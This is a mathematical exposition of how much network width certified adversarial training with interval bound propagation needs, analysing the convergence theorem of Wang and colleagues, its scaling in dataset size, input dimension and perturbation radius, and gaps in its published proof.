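# How much network width certified adversarial training needs, as a function of dataset size, input dimension and perturbation radius

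## What does it mean for certified training to require a certain width?

Certified training is a family of methods for fitting a neural network so that its predictions can be mathematically proved stable under small changes to the input, rather than only shown to withstand the attacks that were tried. At each training step, the method computes a bound on the network's worst performance under any change of the allowed size, then adjusts the weights to improve that bound. Success depends in part on the size of the network. Much of the theory measures size by width, the number m of neurons in a hidden layer, and concerns how m must grow with the number n of training examples, the number d of input coordinates, and the perturbation radius ε, the largest change allowed to any one coordinate.

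Adversarial examples create the need for such proofs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible perturbation of an image can make a network misclassify it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual example of a network that correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a second photograph that a human can't tell apart from the first. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network in the ordinary way to read the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset with 99.2% accuracy, and a simple attack with ε = 0.3 cut that to 6.4%. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that current models that combine vision and language are still vulnerable.

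### The worst-case loss, from below and from above

Around each training input x lies a box of allowed inputs, in which every coordinate may move up or down by at most ε, independently of the others. (Mathematicians call this box the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε.) For an image, each pixel may become slightly brighter or darker. Robust training looks for weights θ that do well on the worst input in each box:

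minimise over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + Δ), y) ]

Here f is the network, y the correct label and Δ the perturbation. Mądry and colleagues made this min-max objective central to the subject. The attacker solves the inner maximisation to find the most harmful perturbation for a given network, while the trainer solves the outer minimisation.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly at scale. It is NP-hard, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) recall in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, and exact verifiers can take time exponential in the size of the network. Training methods therefore put something computable in its place. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, set out the two options as a chain of inequalities:

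loss at an input found by an attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from a certified bound

Attack-based adversarial training approximates the maximum on the left-hand side. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves the input in small steps that raise the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the box. The network then trains on the resulting input. Because this is only one input in the box, its loss can be lower than the worst case but never higher. For example, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, attacked a seemingly robust network on a handwritten eight at ε = 0.1, with 200 PGD steps and ten random restarts. The network still classified the image as an eight, but an exhaustive search of the same box found an image that it classified as a two.

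Certified training uses the right-hand side, an upper bound on the worst-case loss. If this bound is low enough, no attack can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. But the bound may be far above the true worst-case loss, in which case training penalises the network for failures that cannot happen. Kaulen and colleagues note that networks trained this way generally do far worse on unperturbed data than conventionally trained ones.

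### Interval bound propagation by hand

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest of the certified bounds, and the best current methods still build on it. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. This takes about as much compute as running the network twice, which is little enough to repeat at every training step.

The theory of width mostly concerns a small kind of network. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, use one hidden layer and two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1:

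f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_r ReLU(w_r·x), summed over the neurons r = 1, …, m

Neuron r multiplies the input by its weight vector w_r, and ReLU replaces a negative result with zero. The output weights a_r are randomly set to +1 or −1 at the start, and training changes only the w_r. The factor 1/√m keeps the initial output at a moderate size regardless of the number of neurons. The prediction is the sign of f(x), so the network is correct when the margin y·f(x) is positive.

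As the input varies over the box around x, each neuron's value before the ReLU stays between w_r·x − ε‖w_r‖₁ and w_r·x + ε‖w_r‖₁, where ‖w_r‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's weights. ReLU is a nondecreasing function, so applying it to the two ends gives the interval after the ReLU. To bound the margin from below, IBP takes the lower end of this interval for every neuron that supports the correct label (y·a_r = +1) and the upper end for every neuron that opposes it (y·a_r = −1). The certified margin is the sum of these lower ends minus the sum of these upper ends, all divided by √m.

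Take a network with three hidden neurons and the input x = (0.6, 0.4) with label +1.

| Neuron | a_r | w_r | w_r·x | ‖w_r‖₁ | After ReLU, ε = 0.2 | After ReLU, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | (2, 1) | 1.6 | 3 | [1.0, 2.2] | [1.3, 1.9] |
| 2 | −1 | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 2 | [0.6, 1.4] | [0.8, 1.2] |
| 3 | −1 | (−1, 1) | −0.2 | 2 | [0, 0.2] | [0, 0] |

Without a perturbation, the third neuron is off and the margin is (1.6 − 1.0)/√3 ≈ 0.35, so the network classifies the input correctly. At ε = 0.2, the certified margin is (1.0 − 1.4 − 0.2)/√3 ≈ −0.35, which is negative, so IBP gives no certificate.

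Yet the network is robust at this radius. The first two neurons are on throughout the box, and the difference between them is (2x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = x₁. The output is therefore (x₁ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁))/√3. Its minimum is (0.4 − 0.2)/√3 ≈ 0.12, at (0.4, 0.6), where x₁ is as low and x₂ as high as the box allows. Since this minimum is positive, no allowed perturbation changes the answer.

IBP misses this because it bounds each neuron separately. Neuron 1 reaches its lowest value at the corner (0.4, 0.2), neuron 2 its highest at (0.8, 0.6) and neuron 3 its highest at (0.4, 0.6). The certified margin adds up these three extremes, although no single input can be at all three corners. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a more extreme example, a network that adds x to −x. Its output is always zero, but for x between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic returns the range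 from −1 to 1.

At ε = 0.1 the intervals are narrower, and the certified margin is (1.3 − 1.2 − 0)/√3 ≈ 0.06, so the proof succeeds. For this example IBP succeeds up to a radius of about 0.114, but the network is robust up to about 0.267. When IBP fails, the network may therefore still be robust (at radii between these two values) or not (above 0.267), and the IBP calculation alone does not show which.

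With the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−margin)) and ε = 0.2, the true worst-case loss in this example is 0.64. Certified training would optimise the IBP loss, which is 0.88, while adversarial training would optimise the loss found by an attack. A one-step gradient attack starts at x, where the third neuron is off and only x₁ affects the output. It moves to (0.4, 0.4) and finds a loss of 0.58, below the true maximum, because the gradient at x does not account for the third neuron switching on once x₂ is raised far enough.

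IBP's bound can be loose for one set of weights and tight for another, even when both compute the same function. If we change the first weight vector to (1, 0) and the second to (0, 0), and leave the third alone, the network computes the same function as before for inputs with positive coordinates. But neurons 1 and 3 now have their worst values at the same corner, and at ε = 0.2 the certified margin is (0.4 − 0 − 0.2)/√3 ≈ 0.12, equal to the true margin. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives another such pair. Both networks compute the same function, whose values lie between 0 and 1, but on the same inputs interval analysis returns [0, 1] for one network and [0, 1.5] for the other. Certified training can therefore make progress either by making the function itself more robust or by finding weights that give tighter intervals.

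With more than two classes, IBP compares the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible score of each rival. A poster by Wang and colleagues gives the example of a dog picture that the network scores 6.03 for "dog" and 1.36 for "cat". Under perturbation, the lower bound for "dog" is 2.03 and the upper bound for "cat" is 4.36, so the certificate fails.

### Certified error and true robust error

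The certified training error is the share of the n training examples whose certified margin is not positive. The true robust training error is the share that the network misclassifies under at least one allowed perturbation, counting an output of exactly zero as a mistake.

The certified margin is a lower bound on the margin at every point of the box, so if it is positive, the network classifies every point of the box correctly. The true robust error is therefore at most the certified error, and zero certified error implies zero true robust error. The converse is false. On a training set containing only the worked example, with the original weights and ε = 0.2, the true robust error is 0% and the certified error is 100%. An error rate measured by attack is at most the true robust error, so a measured rate of zero does not prove that the true robust error is zero.

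Both of these rates concern only the training set, not accuracy on new data, robust or otherwise. Wang and colleagues' convergence theorem guarantees zero certified training error for a small enough radius and a large enough width. Its assumptions restrict the inputs but not the labels, so it would hold even if the labels were assigned by coin toss, and then no classifier could beat chance on new examples.

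Experimental papers usually report a different measure with a similar name, certified accuracy, which Kaulen and colleagues define as the share of a test set on which a complete verifier proves the network robust. A complete verifier is a slower program that can settle cases where IBP fails. A width that suffices for zero certified error on training data need not suffice for high certified accuracy on test data, or vice versa.

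The methods also differ in what they optimise. Several of the strongest recent ones, including that of Melis and colleagues, mix an attack-based loss with the IBP loss. The mixture is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and a verifier certifies the network after training. The convergence theorem covers training on the pure IBP loss.

### Three kinds of required width

Network size matters because boxes are harder to separate than points. A straight line may divide two groups of points but still cut through the squares around them. A boundary that avoids every square has to bend more, which takes more neurons. Mądry and colleagues saw a consequence of this when they trained digit classifiers of increasing size against PGD attacks. The small networks gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training could have made them accurate.

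But "the width that robustness requires" can mean at least three things, and results about one are easily mistaken for results about another.

The required width can mean the width at which a robust network exists. In *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025) ask how wide a network must be so that, for every dataset of a given size and separation between classes, some choice of weights gives the right label throughout a ball around each training point. They say that the paper concerns expressive capacity, not optimisation, so a proof may set the weights by hand to values that gradient descent might never reach. An existence result also has to specify whether the network should be robust or IBP-certifiable. IBP may fail to certify a robust network, as in the worked example, so the two widths can differ.

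It can mean the width at which a particular training procedure provably finds such a network, as in the theorem for IBP training. The guarantee has a small probability of failure because the weights start at random. The proof has to control the weights throughout training, using inequalities that may be far from tight, so the resulting width depends on the method of proof as well as the difficulty of the task.

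The required width can also mean the width that works in practice. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) trained a standard seven-layer network at half to sixteen times its usual width. They measured the share of training examples IBP could certify, as well as tightness, the ratio of the exact output interval to the IBP interval. A width found this way is specific to one dataset, architecture and training recipe. Recipes also differ from the theory in ways that matter. Gowal and colleagues, for instance, found it necessary to start with ε = 0 and raise it slowly, whereas the theorem for IBP training keeps ε fixed.

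For the same data, architecture and notion of robustness, the existence width is a lower bound on the other widths, since training cannot find a network that does not exist. Any width needed beyond that is due to optimisation. Baader and colleagues make this distinction when they discuss failures of certified training. They reason that a certifiable network of some size exists, so either the trained network was too small or the optimiser did not find the right weights. A failed training run alone is not enough to tell which of these happened.

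Under all three meanings, a sufficient width is one at which success is assured, and a necessary width is one below which failure is assured. A proof that width 1,000,000 suffices does not show that width 50 is too small, which would take a separate argument about narrow networks. Lower bounds are usually about the worst dataset. Egosi and colleagues, for example, prove that a certain width is necessary by constructing one dataset that no narrower network can fit robustly at any depth. An easier dataset of the same size may need much less width.

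Convergence theorems typically state their condition as m ≥ Ω(…), with an expression in n, d and other quantities inside the brackets. This means that the proof works once the width m exceeds some constant times the expression. The expression is therefore a sufficient width, and the theorem does not establish whether a smaller m would also work. The notation can be confusing because in most of computer science Ω denotes a lower bound that no method can beat.

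## What width guarantees zero certified training error?

For interval bound propagation, the only known answer is the convergence theorem of Wang and colleagues. It guarantees that training reaches zero certified training error, with probability at least 1 − q over the random starting weights, if the radius ε is small enough and the width m is at least

m0 / (1 − ε/ε*)², where m0 ~ n^8 d^3 / (q^4 λ0^4) and ε* ~ q² λ0² / (n^4 d^2.5)

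The sign ~ omits constant factors. The number λ0 measures how easily the network can, at the start of training, adjust its answers to different examples independently. The theorem gives no guarantee at any width when the radius is ε* or more.

### The network, the training and the data

The theorem covers the two-class network with one hidden layer described above. Initially, every coordinate of every weight vector w_r is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The loss is the logistic loss of the certified margin, summed over the n examples. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so time t is continuous.

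Wang and colleagues assume that every input coordinate lies between ε and 1, so that no perturbation makes it negative, and that every input has a Euclidean norm of at least some ξ > 0. Rescaling the data satisfies both assumptions.

The other assumption is more restrictive. No point in the box around one example may be parallel to a point in the box around another, which means that no ray from the origin may pass through two boxes. This is needed because the network has no bias terms, so multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, and two parallel inputs always get the same label. In two dimensions with ε = 0.1, the box around (0.6, 0.4) covers every direction between (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5), and no other box may overlap that wedge. The assumption also applies to examples with equal labels. Two nearly identical images of a seven violate it if their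 boxes overlap, although they would be easy to classify.

### How the Gram matrix drives the margins

Let u_i be the certified margin of example i, and let s_i = 1/(1 + exp(u_i)) be the steepness of its logistic loss. The steepness is close to 1 for an example with a very negative margin, exactly 1/2 at a margin of zero, and close to 0 for an example with a large positive margin. Under gradient flow, the chain rule gives

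du_i/dt = Σ_j H_ij s_j

where H_ij is the inner product of the gradients of u_i and u_j with respect to all the hidden weights. These inner products form the n by n Gram matrix H. The entry H_ij records how much a weight change that raises the margin of example j also raises the margin of example i.

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) used this matrix in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* to prove that ordinary training with a squared loss converges. Its entries differ in IBP training. If neuron r supports the correct label and the lower end of its interval is positive, its part of the gradient of u_i is (x_i − ε sign(w_r))/√m. If it opposes the correct label and the upper end is positive, its part is −(x_i + ε sign(w_r))/√m. Otherwise its part is zero. Both bracketed vectors are corners of the box around x_i, and the corner varies from neuron to neuron,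 as in the worked example with three neurons. IBP training therefore resembles ordinary training in which each neuron receives its own perturbed copy of the input, and no single perturbed input reproduces it. Wang and colleagues argue that the earlier proofs for attack-based training don't carry over for this reason, since they rely on a concrete perturbed input.

The total loss L changes at the rate

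dL/dt = −Σ_ij s_i H_ij s_j ≤ −λmin(H) Σ_i s_i²

where λmin(H) is the smallest eigenvalue of H. As long as this eigenvalue is positive, the loss keeps falling and training can't get stuck in a local minimum. The rest of the proof keeps the eigenvalue away from zero for long enough.

At the start of training, each entry of H is an average over m random neurons. The matrix of expected values is H∞, and λ0 is its smallest eigenvalue. The assumption about parallel points ensures that λ0 is positive, by the argument Du and colleagues gave for unperturbed inputs, with the corners replacing those inputs. A width of order (n²/λ0²) log(n/q) is enough to make λmin(H) at least 3λ0/4 at the start, by Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average strays from its expected value. This requirement is mild compared with those that follow.

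### How far a neuron may move

The Gram matrix changes during training, mainly because neurons switch on or off. Suppose every weight vector stays within distance R of its starting point. An input can have norm up to √d, so the ends of a neuron's interval move by at most (1 + ε)√d R. The neuron can switch only if one of these ends started within that distance of zero. Since w_r·x_i starts as a Gaussian with standard deviation at least ξ, the probability of this is of order √d R/ξ.

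Each switch changes an entry of H by up to about d/m, because the inner product of two corners can be as large as (1 + ε)²d. The expected change in an entry is therefore of order d^1.5 R/ξ. To limit the change in the smallest eigenvalue, the proof adds up the changes in all n² entries. It then applies Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity exceeds 1/q times its mean with probability at most q. The total is of order d^1.5 n² R/(ξq), and it stays below λ0/4 if

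R = c q λ0 / (d^1.5 n²), with c = √(2π) ξ/384 ≈ 0.0065 ξ

Within this distance, λmin(H) remains at least λ0/2. Du and colleagues have a similar distance, of order qλ0/n², for inputs of norm 1.

The published argument has two gaps here, but neither invalidates the result. One is that the proof omits the change in the corners when a coordinate of w_r changes sign. A coordinate can change sign only if it started within R of zero, so the missing term is of order εdR, no larger than what the proof already includes.

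The other gap concerns a separate cap on the radius. The proof works only if ε‖w_r‖₁ is small compared with w_r·x_i, so Wang and colleagues require ε ≤ √(2d) R/log(√(2πd/R) ξ). At this cap, their tail bound implies that ‖w_r‖₁ is probably no larger than a logarithm, which is too optimistic because ‖w_r‖₁ is the sum of d standard Gaussian magnitudes, or about 0.8d. A direct repair is to require ε to be at most of order R/√d, or qλ0/(d²n²). Up to constants, even this repaired cap is looser than ε* unless d is larger than about n^4, so ε* is the limit that matters for most datasets.

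### How long training may take

Wang and colleagues bound each example's contribution to a neuron's speed by 1/√m, since s_i is less than 1. By time t, a neuron has therefore moved at most nt/√m. This holds whether or not training is going well. All neurons stay within R until at least

t = R√m/n = c q λ0 √m / (d^1.5 n³)

so a wider network has more time. In a wide network each neuron needs to change only slightly for the output to change a lot. The remaining question is whether training finishes within this window.

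Wang and colleagues state an exponential bound, L(t) ≤ exp(2L(0)) L(0) exp(−λ0t/2), but the proof in their appendix gives λ0/4 in the exponent rather than λ0/2. *Towards Theoretical Analysis and Empirical Improvement of Certified Robust Training* (Wang, 2022), a master's thesis that includes the same result, gives the bound as a separate theorem.

The bound can't hold for long training times. The steepness s_i is at most the example's own loss, so the loss L falls at a rate of at most λmax(H) L², where the largest eigenvalue λmax(H) is at most (1 + ε)²nd. The loss therefore shrinks no faster than about 1/t. The mistake is replacing the sum of the s_i² with the sum of the s_i, which is larger because each s_i is below 1, so the inequality is in the wrong direction.

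The theorem still holds, because zero certified error requires only that every margin be positive. While some example is still uncertified, its steepness is at least 1/2, so Σ s_i² is at least 1/4. With λmin(H) ≥ λ0/2, the loss then falls at a rate of at least λ0/8. The loss starts at L(0) and can't become negative, so the network must certify every training example at some moment before time 8L(0)/λ0. Wang and colleagues get the same time from their exponential bound, apart from a constant added to L(0), and the rest of their proof needs no change.

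### From the time limit to the width

Training finishes within the window if 8L(0)/λ0 is less than c q λ0 √m/(d^1.5 n³). The remaining step is to bound L(0), the IBP loss at the start of training.

Without perturbations, the contributions of neurons with a_r = +1 and a_r = −1 largely cancel, and each example starts with a moderate margin. The expected total loss is proportional to n, and Markov's inequality turns this into a bound of order n/q. With perturbations, IBP shifts every neuron in the direction that lowers the margin, so the shifts add up. There are m shifts of up to about 0.8εd each, and the network divides their sum by √m, which lowers each margin by an amount of order √m dε. The bound on the starting loss becomes

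L(0) ≤ c1 n√m dε/q + c2 n/q + c3

for some constants c1, c2 and c3. Putting this into the time limit gives the paper's last inequality before the theorem:

( c' q λ0²/(d^1.5 n³) − c1 n d ε/q ) √m > c2 n/q + c4

with c' = c/8 and another constant c4. The first term in brackets comes from the longer window of a wider network and the second from its larger starting loss. Both are multiplied by √m, so whether the bracket is positive doesn't depend on the width. It is positive when ε is below ε* = c' q²λ0²/(c1 n^4 d^2.5). Dividing by the bracket and squaring gives m ≥ m0/(1 − ε/ε*)².

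The proof supports the width m0/(1 − ε/ε*)², which agrees with the paper's remarks that the width is n^8 d^3/(λ0^4 q^4) at ε = 0 and grows with ε. The printed theorem instead has a plus sign in the width's denominator, an extra factor qλ0 in its numerator, and n³ in place of n^4 in the radius cap. Wang's thesis and the conference poster by Wang and colleagues correct the sign but keep the other two differences.

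Each step of the proof contributes some of the powers in m0:

| Step | Contribution to √m0 |
|---|---|
| Keeping the Gram matrix stable (1/R) | n² d^1.5 / (q λ0) |
| Speed of a neuron, with n examples acting on it | n |
| Loss at the start | n / q |
| Rate at which the loss falls | 1 / λ0 |
| Product | n^4 d^1.5 / (q² λ0²) |

Squaring the product gives m0. Four of the eight powers of n come from adding up the changes in all n² entries of the Gram matrix as if they all pushed the smallest eigenvalue in the same direction. A finer analysis might well give a smaller power of n. The cap ε* has one more power of d than the product because ‖w_r‖₁ grows in proportion to d.

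The constants are large as well. The factor in front of m0 includes (8/c)², which is about 1.5 million divided by ξ².

Two steps of the proof also understate the effect of large inputs. The bound on a neuron's speed assumes each corner has length at most 1, and the bound on the starting loss treats the input norm as a constant, although the assumptions allow norms of up to √d. For inputs that large, restoring the missing factors raises the power of d from 3 to 5 in m0 and from 2.5 to 3 in the cap.

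### How the requirement scales

With λ0 held fixed, the formulas give the following changes:

| Change | Effect on m0 | Effect on ε* |
|---|---|---|
| n doubles | 256 times as large | 16 times as small |
| d doubles | 8 times as large | 5.7 times as small |
| q halves | 16 times as large | 4 times as small |

The required width also rises steeply as the radius nears the cap. It is 4 times m0 at 50% of ε*, 100 times at 90%, and 10,000 times at 99%.

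Suppose the radius is 10% of the cap ε*, where 1.23 times m0 neurons are enough. If the number of examples doubles, the cap shrinks by a factor of 16. The same radius is then 1.6 times the cap, so the theorem no longer applies. To stay at 10% of the cap, the radius would have to be 16 times smaller, and the width would still have to grow 256-fold.

### What λ0 depends on

In practice λ0 doesn't stay fixed when n, d or ε changes, so these figures aren't clean power laws.

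At ε = 0, the entry of H∞ for examples i and j is x_i·x_j (π − θ)/(2π), where θ is the angle between the two inputs, up to signs that don't affect the eigenvalues. For two inputs of length 1, λ0 is 0.5 if they are at right angles, 0.33 at 60 degrees and 0.035 at 10 degrees. Since m0 has λ0^4 in its denominator, moving the inputs from 90 to 10 degrees apart raises m0 by a factor of about 42,000, with n and d unchanged. A single pair of similar images can therefore largely determine the width required for a whole dataset, even if both have the same label.

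Adding examples cannot raise λ0, because the smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is no larger than that of any block obtained by deleting some rows and the matching columns. Doubling the dataset with new examples at the same radius therefore multiplies m0 by at least 256.

A higher input dimension doesn't always require more width. Replacing every pixel of every image with two copies of itself adds no information and leaves the angles between images unchanged, but it doubles d, all the inner products, λ0 and ξ². With the missing input norms restored, m0 at ε = 0 is proportional to d^5/(ξ²λ0^4). The numerator and the denominator both grow 32-fold, so the required width doesn't change. How much width a higher resolution requires therefore depends on how the extra pixels change the geometry of the data.

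The eigenvalue λ0 also depends on the radius, so ε appears on both sides of the condition ε < ε*. Wang and colleagues suspect that λ0 becomes very small at large radii, because IBP training on two MNIST digits got stuck near random guessing there. The formulas suggest one way this can happen. Under IBP, a neuron that supports the correct label is active only if w_r·x_i exceeds ε‖w_r‖₁. With d = 784 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 63, while the left-hand side has a standard deviation of at most 28. At initialization, then, at most about 1% of the supporting neurons are active, while nearly all of the opposing ones are. If the same neurons are active for every example of a class, the gradients depend only linearly on the inputs, and the Gram matrix of more than d + 1 such examples has an eigenvalue close to zero.

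At the very small radii that the theorem allows, this effect is usually slight.

### The lazy regime

Proofs of this type rely on the network's weights staying close to their random initial values. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang et al., 2022) defines the lazy regime as the set of networks of width m in which every neuron's weight vector is within C/√m of its initial value, for some constant C. In this regime, the network's output is almost linear in its weights, and the network fits the data through many tiny changes to them.

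In the proof for IBP, ordinary training (ε = 0) falls in this regime because L(0) doesn't grow with the width, and each neuron's total movement up to the time limit shrinks like 1/√m. For ε > 0, the bound on L(0) contains a √m term, so the proof shows only that each neuron stays within the fixed distance R.

Lazy networks, whose weights stay close to their initial values, are provably vulnerable to small input perturbations. For an input of length 1, the output of such a network is of moderate size, but its gradient with respect to the input has length about √d. A step of length about 1/√d along the gradient is therefore enough to change the sign of the output. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this holds for all networks in the lazy regime at once, however they were trained. They point out that this includes adversarial training, as long as the weights stay in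 that regime. For any data distribution on the unit sphere, the robust test error at an ℓ2 radius of about 1/√d is at least 90%.

This is compatible with the theorem for IBP, whose radii are far smaller. But a box with ε of about 1/√d contains the ℓ2 ball of that radius, so no proof that keeps the weights within C/√m of their initial values can certify such boxes, at least for the widths that the result covers.

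The theorem covers widths from d^2.4 to a constant times exp(d^0.24). If that constant is 1, the range is empty until d reaches about three million, so the theorem may not apply to images of ordinary size. The experiments are better evidence at those sizes. In trained two-layer networks, robust accuracy dropped sharply at perturbations of about 1/√d, and it improved when the weights could move further from their initial values. Larger certified radii probably require training outside the lazy regime, but the Gram matrix argument doesn't work there.

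### Later convergence results

Wang and colleagues left three extensions to future work: a weaker condition on ε, schedules that raise ε during training, and deeper networks. As of December 2026, no published theorem seems to cover any of these for IBP training, or to give a sufficient width for certified training with a relaxation tighter than intervals.

For deeper networks, the theory mostly concerns the bounds, not whether training converges. Mao and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which IBP gives the same output box as optimal bounds in deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no ReLU. They also show that tightness increases under IBP training. Wang's thesis studies how intervals widen from layer to layer in an untrained network. Under a widely used initialisation, a layer with 32,768 inputs per neuron makes the average interval about 45 times as wide.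 The thesis proposes smaller starting weights, which keep the average interval width constant across layers. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this initialisation because it assumes weights of variance 1.

The difference between gradient flow and actual gradient descent may matter more than it seems. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) analyses ordinary training on just two examples, the input −1 with label −1 and the input 1 with label 1. Gradient flow converges to the network with the largest robust margin. Gradient descent with finite steps does too, but the gap shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps. The theorem for IBP requires only positive certified margins, which are much easier to reach than the largest margin, but it does not specify how small the steps must be.

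Other convergence results concern a different kind of certified training, in which an attacker may alter the training data. *FullCert* (2024) describes this as running gradient descent on infinitely many datasets at the same time. With exact bounds, it converges if and only if ordinary gradient descent converges on each of the altered datasets. The proof assumes bounded gradients, full-batch updates and a convex problem with a single optimum, but training a neural network is not such a problem. With interval bounds, according to *MIBP-Cert* (2024), over-approximations accumulate from one iteration to the next, and the bounds on the weights can explode even at a local minimum. *MIBP-Cert* replaces the intervals with an exact optimisation problem that takes more computation to solve. IBP training against perturbed inputs avoids this accumulation because its weights are ordinary numbers, and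 it computes fresh intervals from them at every step.

Networks can also be trained without gradient descent. Pilanci and Ergen rewrote the training of a two-layer ReLU network as a convex problem, in which every local minimum is global. *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) builds on this result. For ordinary training with a penalty on large weights, some optimal network has at most n + 1 active neurons. Finding it exactly takes time exponential in the rank of the data matrix, which in many cases equals d, but Bai and colleagues show that randomly sampling a number of activation patterns that grows linearly with n gives a nearly optimal solution. They extend the method to adversarial training with three common loss functions. *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci,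 2024) gives a similar convex program for networks with polynomial activations and proves that it reaches the global optimum.

None of these methods optimises the IBP loss, so they don't give a width for zero certified error. But they make it plausible that the eighth power of n comes more from the analysis of gradient flow than from the number of neurons the data require.

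## Why can extra width not make up for a large radius?

Under interval bound propagation, a wider network starts with a worse certified margin, which cancels the advantage that width gives to training. The certified margin of an untrained network is negative by an amount proportional to ε√m, where m is the width. Moving every neuron by a fixed distance can raise the margin by at most an amount also proportional to √m. The distance the neurons must move therefore depends on the radius and the data but not on m. The convergence theorem holds only up to a threshold ε* because its proof allows the neurons to move only a very short distance.

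### The certified margin of an untrained network

Wang and colleagues bound the starting loss from above but don't compute the average margin. A short derivation gives it exactly.

Take one neuron with random weight vector w, and write z = w·x and s = ε‖w‖₁, so that its interval before the ReLU runs from z − s to z + s. The neuron is equally likely to support the correct label, where IBP adds the lower end, or to oppose it, where IBP subtracts the upper end. Its average contribution is therefore

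½ E[ReLU(z − s)] − ½ E[ReLU(z + s)]

The vectors w and −w are equally likely. Replacing w with −w reverses the sign of z and leaves s alone, so ReLU(z + s) has the same average as ReLU(s − z). Because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t for every number t, the average contribution equals ½ E[z − s], which is −½ E[s]. The absolute value of a standard Gaussian averages √(2/π), so E[s] = εd√(2/π). Each neuron thus contributes −εd/√(2π). Adding up m neurons and dividing by √m gives

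average certified margin at the start = −εd √(m/(2π))

Neither the input nor the label appears in this formula. For MNIST images (d = 784) and a width of 80,000, the average is about −88 at ε = 0.001 and −3,540 at ε = 0.04. The standard deviation doesn't grow with the width and is at most about 20 at the smaller radius and 23 at the larger one, so a favorable draw of the weights won't offset the negative average.

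Most of this deficit comes from the looseness of IBP. At ε = 0.001, the worst input perturbation lowers an untrained network's margin by only about εd/√π, or 0.44, and the IBP figure is 200 times as large. A single perturbation raises the margin through some neurons and lowers it through others, so most of its effects cancel. IBP adds up separate worst cases, which leaves out this cancellation.

The exact average shows that the √m term in the upper bound of Wang and colleagues (their Lemma 7) is not an artefact of the proof. The logistic loss is convex and always exceeds minus the margin, so the average starting loss is at least nεd√(m/(2π)). Lemma 7 is loose only in smaller ways. It counts the full shift ε‖w_r‖₁ for every neuron, although the ReLU removes half of it on average. It also applies Markov's inequality to the whole shift, which adds an unnecessary factor of 1/q to the √m term.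 Without that factor, ε* would be proportional to q instead of q².

### How far the neurons must move

Suppose that training moves each weight vector by a distance of at most R. As in the proof of the theorem, this limits how far each end of a neuron's interval can move. For an input of norm ‖x‖, the limit is R(‖x‖ + ε√d). The ReLU can't enlarge this change. Adding up m neurons and dividing by √m gives

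change in the certified margin ≤ √m R (‖x‖ + ε√d)

To certify even one typical example, this change must make up the starting deficit of εd√(m/(2π)). Both sides contain √m, which leaves

R ≥ εd / (√(2π) (‖x‖ + ε√d))

The random spread of the starting margin adds a correction that vanishes as the width grows.

A typical MNIST digit has a norm of about 9.4, so each neuron's allowance R must be at least 0.03 at ε = 0.001 and at least 1.2 at ε = 0.04. These distances are small compared with the initial length of a weight vector, which is about 28, but the theorem's proof requires a much smaller R. For a training set of two such digits and a failure probability of 10%, R in the proof is at most about 0.000003. In a very wide network, a movement this small can certify only radii below one ten-millionth.

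In general, if the input norm stays fixed, the proof's value of R limits the radius to the order of qλ0/(n²d^2.5). The threshold ε* has the same power of d, but the limit on training time makes it smaller by a further factor of about qλ0/n². A better analysis of the training time could therefore raise ε* to at most that order, as long as the proof keeps the neurons within the same R.

In the lazy regime, where each neuron moves by at most C/√m, extra width reduces the radius that IBP can certify. The movement can raise the margin by at most a constant, C(‖x‖ + ε√d), while the deficit grows with √m. The largest certifiable radius is therefore of order C‖x‖/(d√m), so a network four times as wide can certify only half the radius. This bound has no upper limit on width, unlike the vulnerability theorem of Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, which covers a limited range of widths. However, the bound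 applies only to IBP certificates, while their theorem is about true robustness.

### What the argument leaves open

The argument rules out certification only when the weights stay close to their initial values, and moving the neurons further can allow a much larger radius. For a random neuron and a typical MNIST digit, |w·x| is around 9 and ‖w‖₁ is about 626, so the neuron's interval usually contains zero once ε exceeds about 0.015. If the weights are proportional to the digit, the whole interval stays above zero up to a radius of about 0.86. Turning a random weight vector in that direction means moving it by roughly its own length. This would completely change the Gram matrix, so a proof would need another way to show that the loss keeps falling.

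Moving the weights a long way isn't enough either, because they can all shrink or grow by the same factor without the network certifying anything new. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies the certified margin by that number and leaves its sign unchanged. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues observe that this scaling also leaves predictions unchanged, and extend their theorem from the lazy regime to all positive multiples of the networks in it.

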